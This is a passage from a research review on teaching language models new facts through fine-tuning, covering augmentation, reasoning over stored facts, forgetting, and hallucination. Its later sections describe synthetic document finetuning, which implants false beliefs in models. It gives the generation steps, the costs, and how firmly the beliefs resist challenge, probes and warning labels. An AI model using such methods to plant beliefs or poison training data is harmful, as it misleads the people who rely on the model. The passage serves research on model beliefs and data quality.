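On the animal and object articles, augmented fine-tuning often beat the prompt as well. It even improved answers to reworded questions about stated facts. Held-out categories remained hard for every method. The global prompt generally gave the best results, though the differences between prompts were small.

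Models trained with ordinary fine-tuning also scored above chance on reversals in these articles, which they did not do for the celebrities. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the models can use related facts to find the answer. A model that has read "birds include eagles" may connect eagles with birds because it has also read that eagles have wings. Although this is association rather than proof, it means the reversal curse may be less severe in a collection of related facts than in a list of isolated ones.

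Accuracy also improved when the researchers made each sentence of the augmented text a separate training example. If a document states a fact and then rephrases it, the first version makes the second easy to predict, so the second adds little to the loss and hardly changes the weights. When the document is split, the model must predict the second version without seeing the first. Without augmentation, splitting sometimes lowered accuracy.

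### Teaching the model to reason over what it has stored

Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, asked whether a model could draw such conclusions itself when a question arrives. They trained Gemini 2.5 Flash in three stages:

1. Fine-tune the model on documents about two separate structures of invented categories, with 7,140 documents for each.
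2. Show it a few examples of how to recall related facts and check them. A teacher model writes these examples with the correct answers in its prompt.
3. Use reinforcement learning on 974 questions to reward reasoning that ends in a correct answer.

The second and third stages used only the first structure. The second structure has different names and some different properties, so it tests whether the skill carries over. The comparison models were also trained with reinforcement learning, but without written reasoning. One of them had trained on augmented text about the first structure.

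Each question asks for a complete list, such as everything that is true of a category. If P is the share of the model's answers that are right and R is the share of the right answers that it gives, the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A list can get a decent score from facts the documents state directly alone, so the researchers also measured recall of the unstated facts and reached similar conclusions.

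The reasoning model clearly beat the augmented model on the first structure wherever a chain of facts led to the answer. On syllogisms, it did nearly as well as a model with all the documents in its prompt. It did about as well on the second structure as on the first, while the augmented model did no better than a model trained with ordinary fine-tuning.

On strict reversals, however, where no other chain of facts leads to the answer, augmentation did better than reasoning on the first structure. Reasoning did better on the second, but still scored far below the model with the documents in its prompt.

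### Proposing names and checking them

The invented celebrities show how a model can use reasoning to get from a description to a name. In one example, the question describes a free-diver who swam with the Kraken. The model recalls one celebrity after another, along with each one's description, and rejects those that don't match. It recalls each fact in the direction it learned, from name to description, so it never has to reverse one.

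The model can find a name this way only if it generates it, so the researchers had trained it to produce random names from the list of 120. Its accuracy on a single attempt was still low but rose with repeated attempts. The ordinary fine-tuned model still failed after 16 attempts. The reasoning model also repeated names it had already rejected and often made mistakes in its checks.

A rough calculation shows how much the checking matters. Suppose the model proposes k of N names in random order without repeats and stops at the first one it accepts. If it accepts the right name with probability v and each wrong name with probability f, its chance of success is

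$$P = \frac{v}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(1-f)^{j-1}$$

The table uses 120 names and assumes v = 0.9.

| Chance of accepting a wrong name | 20 proposals | All 120 names |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 90% |
| 1% | 14% | 53% |
| 5% | 10% | 15% |

With a 5% error rate, going through the whole list is hardly better than proposing 20 names and checking them perfectly. A collection with thousands of people would be even harder, unless the description helped the model propose likely names first.

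### Does augmentation copy the test into the training text?

The local prompt has the generator reverse comparisons, and the test consists of reversed comparisons. Since "femp are more dangerous than glon" has one obvious reversal, some generated sentences are probably identical to test items. Chaudhry and colleagues think this copying explains augmentation's advantage on strict reversals, so they left augmentation out of the celebrity test. Augmentation gave no benefit on their second structure without generated text about that structure, which supports their objection. Shi similarly found that CaKE, a method that adds reasoning exercises written by a language model, helped only with questions whose answers were already in its training text.

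This counts against the claim that augmentation teaches a model to draw conclusions, but much less against augmentation as a way to inject knowledge. The generator derived each conclusion from the source documents without access to the test, and a user who gets the right answer has no reason to mind that the model memorised it.

The drawback is that the generator has to write every conclusion in advance. The global prompt gives it the whole collection once for each document. For the 609 MultiHop-RAG articles, a single pass would take about 730 million input tokens, and doubling the collection would quadruple that number. Reasoning avoids this work but makes every answer longer. So far, the evidence that it carries over to new documents comes from one model and one kind of invented structure.

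### Why MultiHop-RAG scores still rise

Models trained on separate facts usually can't combine them directly. But in the comparison by Tang and colleagues, SPA, Active Reading and EntiGraph each raised scores by at least 11 points on MultiHop-RAG, where most questions draw on several articles. The comparison scored only the first sentence of each answer, so the models had little room to write out their reasoning.

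Some of the generated text may already state the joined fact. SoG is designed to produce such text by following links between articles. The three methods in the comparison give the generator one article at a time, so it can join two facts only if the article contains both or the generator supplies what is missing from its own knowledge. News articles often repeat background from earlier coverage, so one article may contain both facts fairly often.

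The type of question probably matters too. When clues from different articles all point to the same name, the question is more like the biomedical ones with a shared answer than the chained ones. A model that has learned only one of the clues may still answer correctly, but this can't explain gains on questions that compare two articles.

Scores for each type of question would help distinguish these explanations. A stricter test would be to remove every generated passage that contains facts from more than one of the articles a question is based on, then retrain and retest the model.

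## What does this training damage, and does it teach errors too?

New facts go into the same weights as a model's earlier knowledge and skills, so learning a set of documents can make the model slightly or severely worse at other things, depending on the training. It can also make the model give more false answers. The model may learn the generator's mistakes too, because it can learn a plausible falsehood from synthetic text about as readily as a truth.

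### Learning the news and losing other skills

Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, measured learning and forgetting in the same runs. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 117 news articles from 2023 and 2024 (at most about 410,000 tokens), together with up to 40 synthetic versions of each. They tested learning with 468 closed-book questions about the news, and forgetting with the model's average accuracy on seven standard tests of common sense, school science and reading.

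Accuracy on questions about the news rose with the number of rewrites. When trained on text generated with Maini and colleagues' four prompts, three for rephrasing and one for questions and answers, the model did about as well as with a search that put the best-matching article in the prompt. It did worse without the question prompt, especially when GPT-4o wrote the training text. GPT-4o also wrote the test questions, so the questions and answers it wrote for training may have resembled them.

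As the amount of training text grew, average accuracy on the seven other tests first rose above the original model's and then fell. The early rise probably doesn't mean the model became more capable. These tests compare the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options, which may suit base models better than chat models. A little next-token training may have made the chat model behave more like a base model, which could also have hidden some early forgetting.

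The method that caused the most forgetting used a specialised generator to turn each article into tasks with answers. The model learned little more about the news from these tasks than from the original articles, so the forgetting wasn't simply a result of learning more.

Abonizio and colleagues also found that retrieval lowered the average on the seven tests more than any training method did. But they measured this by putting news text in front of every test question, even questions about school science. A search system can leave out passages that don't match the question. The effect of retrieved text also disappears once the text is removed, while damage to the weights from training remains.

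### Moving the weights part of the way back

Kou and colleagues found much heavier losses when they trained four models with about 3 to 4 billion weights on questions and answers about two document collections. Their method for limiting the damage, IAR, has three stages:

1. *Inject.* The model learns to write out each document from its opening, from a summary or outline, or from a short instruction.
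2. *Align.* It trains on questions and answers about the documents, with only the answers counting towards the loss.
3. *Recover.* A program merges the trained model with the original one.

The simplest way to merge them is

$$\theta_R = \theta_0 + \lambda\,(\theta_{IA} - \theta_0)$$

where θ₀ is the original model, θ_IA is the model after the first two stages, and λ is the share of the change to keep. This can work if undoing part of the change restores general abilities faster than it erases the new facts. The researchers tried 12 merges for each model, including more elaborate ones, and chose between them with a separate set of validation questions.

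Three tests measured general ability. IFEval checks whether a model follows precise instructions, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and MSBench contains a range of requests. The table averages the results over the four models and two collections.

| Model | Questions about the documents | General tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.4% | 66.5% |
| Trained on questions and answers only | 44.4% | 35.8% |
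| IAR | 48.0% | 47.9% |

IAR scored 12.1 points higher on the general tests than ordinary training on questions and answers, but still 18.6 points below the original models, so it avoided about two fifths of the loss that ordinary training caused.

Some of the loss may come from the format of the model's answers. After ordinary training on one of the collections, Qwen3-4B scored 8.8% on MMLU, where random guessing gives 25%. A score that far below chance suggests that the model often failed to name an option within the ten tokens the test allowed, so it may still have had much of the knowledge.

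The 12.1 points also don't measure the effect of merging alone, because IAR trains on different text. Results for three larger models, all on the same collection, compare each model before and after merging.

| Model | Documents, before merging | Documents, after | General tests, original model | General tests, before merging | General tests, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.5% | 56.8% | 78.5% | 39.2% | 54.1% |
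| Qwen3-14B | 60.5% | 59.6% | 81.3% | 45.3% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.9% | 62.8% | 82.3% | 53.5% | 71.3% |

Merging lowered scores on the documents by about one point and restored 15 to 24 points of general ability, without further training. This tradeoff is worthwhile, but it leaves all three models well below their original general ability. Low-rank adapters often preserved individual general abilities better than IAR did, though they usually taught the model less about the documents. Mixing in replay data also preserved several of Qwen3-4B's general scores well.

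### Does new knowledge lead to more false answers?

Many researchers have suspected that training a model to give answers it has no basis for teaches it to make things up. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on Google's PaLM 2-S with questions about Wikidata facts, such as who founded an organisation. They first asked the model each question many times, using different example questions in the prompt and some random sampling. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

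The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, its accuracy on the test questions fell. A simple linear formula described the results well:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here k is the share of the training set made up of known facts the model has learned, u is the corresponding share for unknown facts, and accuracy is in per cent. Learning a known fact therefore raised accuracy about as much as learning an unknown one lowered it.

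The next table compares training sets that each contain only one kind of fact. "Stopped early" means training stopped at the best validation score, usually after five to ten passes, and "full training" means 50 passes.

| Facts in the training set | All test questions, stopped early | All test questions, full training | Questions the model had always answered correctly, stopped early | The same questions, full training |
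|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answered correctly before | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Sometimes answered correctly before | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After full training on unknown facts, the model wrongly answered nearly half of the questions it had always answered correctly before. Gekhman and colleagues found that either stopping early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of the harm. Neither is much use for knowledge injection, because its purpose is to teach unknown facts, and at the early stopping point the model had learned only a small fraction of them.

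The result may not carry over fully to synthetic corpora. The model saw each fact as one question with a bare answer, repeated up to 50 times, whereas methods like EntiGraph present each fact in many forms and make only a few passes. The researchers also used wrong answers as a proxy for hallucination, so some of the drop may be ordinary forgetting. But Lin and colleagues saw a similar drop in earlier knowledge when Active Reading texts about the test pages dominated the training data.

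*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes two possible explanations from earlier research for why learning new facts leads to hallucinations. A fine-tuned model may answer unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers it learned for unfamiliar training examples. Newly learned answers may also become more probable where they are irrelevant. In both cases, the model would give one of its new answers to a question about something else.

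A model can also invent details about the new documents, as models did in the closed-book summaries that Yang and colleagues collected. Varied training text seems to reduce this, since models trained on EntiGraph text made fewer false claims in those summaries than models trained on paraphrases.

### Mistakes in the rewrites

A trained model can repeat falsehoods it learned from the generator's text. Even a low error rate produces many false sentences in a large corpus. If EntiGraph's 455 million tokens form sentences of 20 tokens each and 1% of the sentences are false, the corpus contains about 230,000 false sentences, or more than 800 for each article. The 1% is an assumption for illustration.

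The main precaution is to give the generator the source text with every request. A bug in research on false facts suggests how much this matters. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) meant to have a language model write documents from a detailed description of an invented state of affairs, then revise them. They initially reported that revision greatly improved the training. Two months later they found that the model writing the first drafts had never received the description, so some drafts contradicted it and revision had been correcting them. Once they fixed the bug, revision helped much less.

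Prompts can also forbid outside facts, as SPA's prompts for base models do, and filters can remove bad output. Kou and colleagues used both grounding and filtering. Their generator picks out names and other reference points in a passage and writes questions that make sense without the passage. A language model checks the questions, and then the generator uses the same passage to answer those that remain. In 45 cases, the program couldn't parse the checker's output and kept the question anyway.

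Kou and colleagues ran an automatic check on the final 26,509 question-answer pairs and found no missing fields or duplicates, and only one question that referred to "the text". But a pair that passes this check can still contain a false answer. They also measured how much the answers' wording overlaps with the source, but warn that this doesn't measure accuracy, because a correct answer may paraphrase. They say such checks can't replace human validation.

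The kind of mistake probably matters as much as the number of mistakes. If the generator gives the wrong town for Tarnholm Optics once and the right town in a thousand other passages, the target model will most likely learn the right one. But if the source is ambiguous and the generator misreads it the same way every time, the target model never sees the correct version. Comparing the rewrites wouldn't reveal this mistake, because they would all agree.

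### Teaching a model something false on purpose

Experiments with deliberate falsehoods show how a model responds when the rewrites consistently agree on something untrue. In synthetic document finetuning, researchers train a model on invented documents that treat a chosen claim as true. Wang and colleagues, a team mainly at Anthropic, generate the documents in these steps:

1. Write a "universe context", a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true.
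2. Extract the key facts from it.
3. For each key fact, have a language model list types of document that might mention it, such as news reports or textbooks.
4. Turn each type into specific ideas, and write several documents for each idea.
5. Have a language model criticise and revise every document.

This method closely resembles the ones used for true documents. The universe context replaces the source corpus, and the list of document types serves the same purpose as the study strategies in Active Reading. The method also works for true facts. Wang and colleagues found that synthetic documents taught models about real recent events as well as real web documents did, and sometimes better.

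In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply models absorb such claims. For each of 24 false facts, they generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, which cost around $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained a separate low-rank adapter for each fact on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a much larger model than most studies in this field train. They say a model believes a claim if it treats the claim like things it learned in pretraining, and they tested this in three ways.

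To measure **generality**, the researchers tested whether trained models used a false claim when the prompt didn't mention it. One such claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe temperature-related safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. A second model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one. Trained models mostly used the false claims in both practical tasks and more indirect reasoning, except for the most absurd claims.

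**Robustness.** The trained models usually held on to the claim when the researchers challenged it. The researchers told the models that their recent training had included something false and that they should reason from first principles, asked them to find the errors in a text that contained the claim, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against it for four turns. The models sometimes tried to persuade Claude instead. Qwen3-32B, trained on six of the facts, changed its answers very little even when it reasoned for up to about 1,200 tokens.

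Probes trained to separate true from false statements on general topics classified most of the implanted claims as true and the real facts they replaced as false. By itself, this is weak evidence that the model internally represents the claims as true, because stating a claim in a persuasive prompt to a model that had not been trained on it had much the same effect.

The researchers trained a stricter probe using examples of false implanted claims. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B, and included another 20 facts in the test that they hadn't implanted. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 facts, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each fact. The probe recognised most of the false claims, but it may have relied partly on the style of the documents, which used words for surprise more often than ordinary web pages do.

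### Which falsehoods fail

The main factor was how plausible the claim had been to the model before training.

| Type of false claim | Example | Under challenge | Stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its bid to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually held | Missed all of them |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually held | Missed three of five |
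| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself with methane from the air | Usually held | Detected |
| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often failed | Detected |

The results for the most recent events should be read with some caution. Many of the true events were surprising, so the false versions sounded likely even to an untrained model. Models also often refused to answer open questions about these events, and the researchers left the refusals out of their counts.

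Even absurd claims had some effect. In the earlier experiments, Claude 3.5 Haiku used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but recognised it as false when shown descriptions of that law and the correct one. A model can therefore apply a false fact and still reject it when asked about it directly, so testing it in only one of these ways would give the wrong impression.

The training instilled the false claims in larger models at least as strongly as in smaller ones, across several families of open models with 1 to 72 billion weights.

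Stating a claim in a prompt was much less effective than training on documents about it. Slocum and colleagues had Claude write 20 persuasive prompts for each claim and used the best one. Models given that prompt used the claim in their work but often abandoned it when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that models trained to accept facts from their prompts hold to them more firmly than models that are only prompted, but still give them up after repeated objections. Models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact held on to it better.

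The first row of the table is the most relevant to someone training a model on obscure documents. A firm's internal files, like events after the training cutoff, contain facts that nothing in the model's earlier training contradicts. If the generator consistently gets such a fact wrong, the earlier training won't contradict the error either, and a probe might not detect it afterwards.

Teaching a model false claims and training it on rewrites also take comparable amounts of text. Models typically learned false claims after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and EntiGraph averaged 1.7 million tokens per QuALITY article. Not every passage about an article mentions the same fact, so a single error is repeated less often than a deliberate falsehood. But it may also need less repetition, since it doesn't have to replace anything the model has already learned.

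### Variety makes false facts stick as well

Slocum and colleagues also varied the number of different prompts used to generate the 40,000 documents. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of the universe context. Variety made little difference when the researchers asked models about the claim directly, but models trained on more varied documents were much better at applying the claim in indirectly related tasks. Varied documents therefore help a model use false facts as well as true ones.

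Starting from poor documents, the researchers also got large improvements by removing contradictions and stating the claim more directly. Making the documents more realistic helped much less. Replacing invented experts and institutions with famous ones, or removing them altogether, made almost no difference.

Warning the model that the documents were false gave surprisingly little protection against learning their claims. The researchers put a notice at the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A second version also listed the false parts. Both weakened belief in the most absurd claims but had little or no effect on the others. Before this training, the model could easily tell from the notice that the documents were false when asked, but this evidently didn't lead it to discount them during training.

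One instruction that did work was a system prompt that described the facts as false and told the model to pretend they were true. After the researchers trained the model on conversations with this prompt and then removed it, the model no longer treated the facts as true. They suggest that the model had learned to play a role, and that the training had not changed what it normally says. Adding the same instruction to ordinary documents worked less well.

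These results suggest that labeling unreliable material instead of removing it may not work. A note that a policy has expired, or that a rewrite may contain errors, might have as little effect as the warnings did. The experiments didn't test such notes, and a note that also gives the correct information might work better.

### Facts that appear where they don't belong

Training on one subject can also make a model bring it up too often. One model had learned a false story about the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. When asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy, it mentioned Relyvrio. This resembles the spread of newly learned answers to irrelevant contexts, except that the out-of-place answer isn't necessarily false.

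Slocum and colleagues reduced the problem by training on equal numbers of synthetic documents and ordinary web pages. They reduced it further by starting every synthetic document with the same short marker and excluding the marker from the loss. The model still learns the facts, and it learns to write about the subject when it sees the marker. But it is never trained to produce the marker itself, so it is less likely to raise the subject elsewhere.

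Even with both measures, the models mentioned the subject somewhat more often than the original model did. Training on fewer synthetic documents also reduced these mentions, but the models learned the facts less well.
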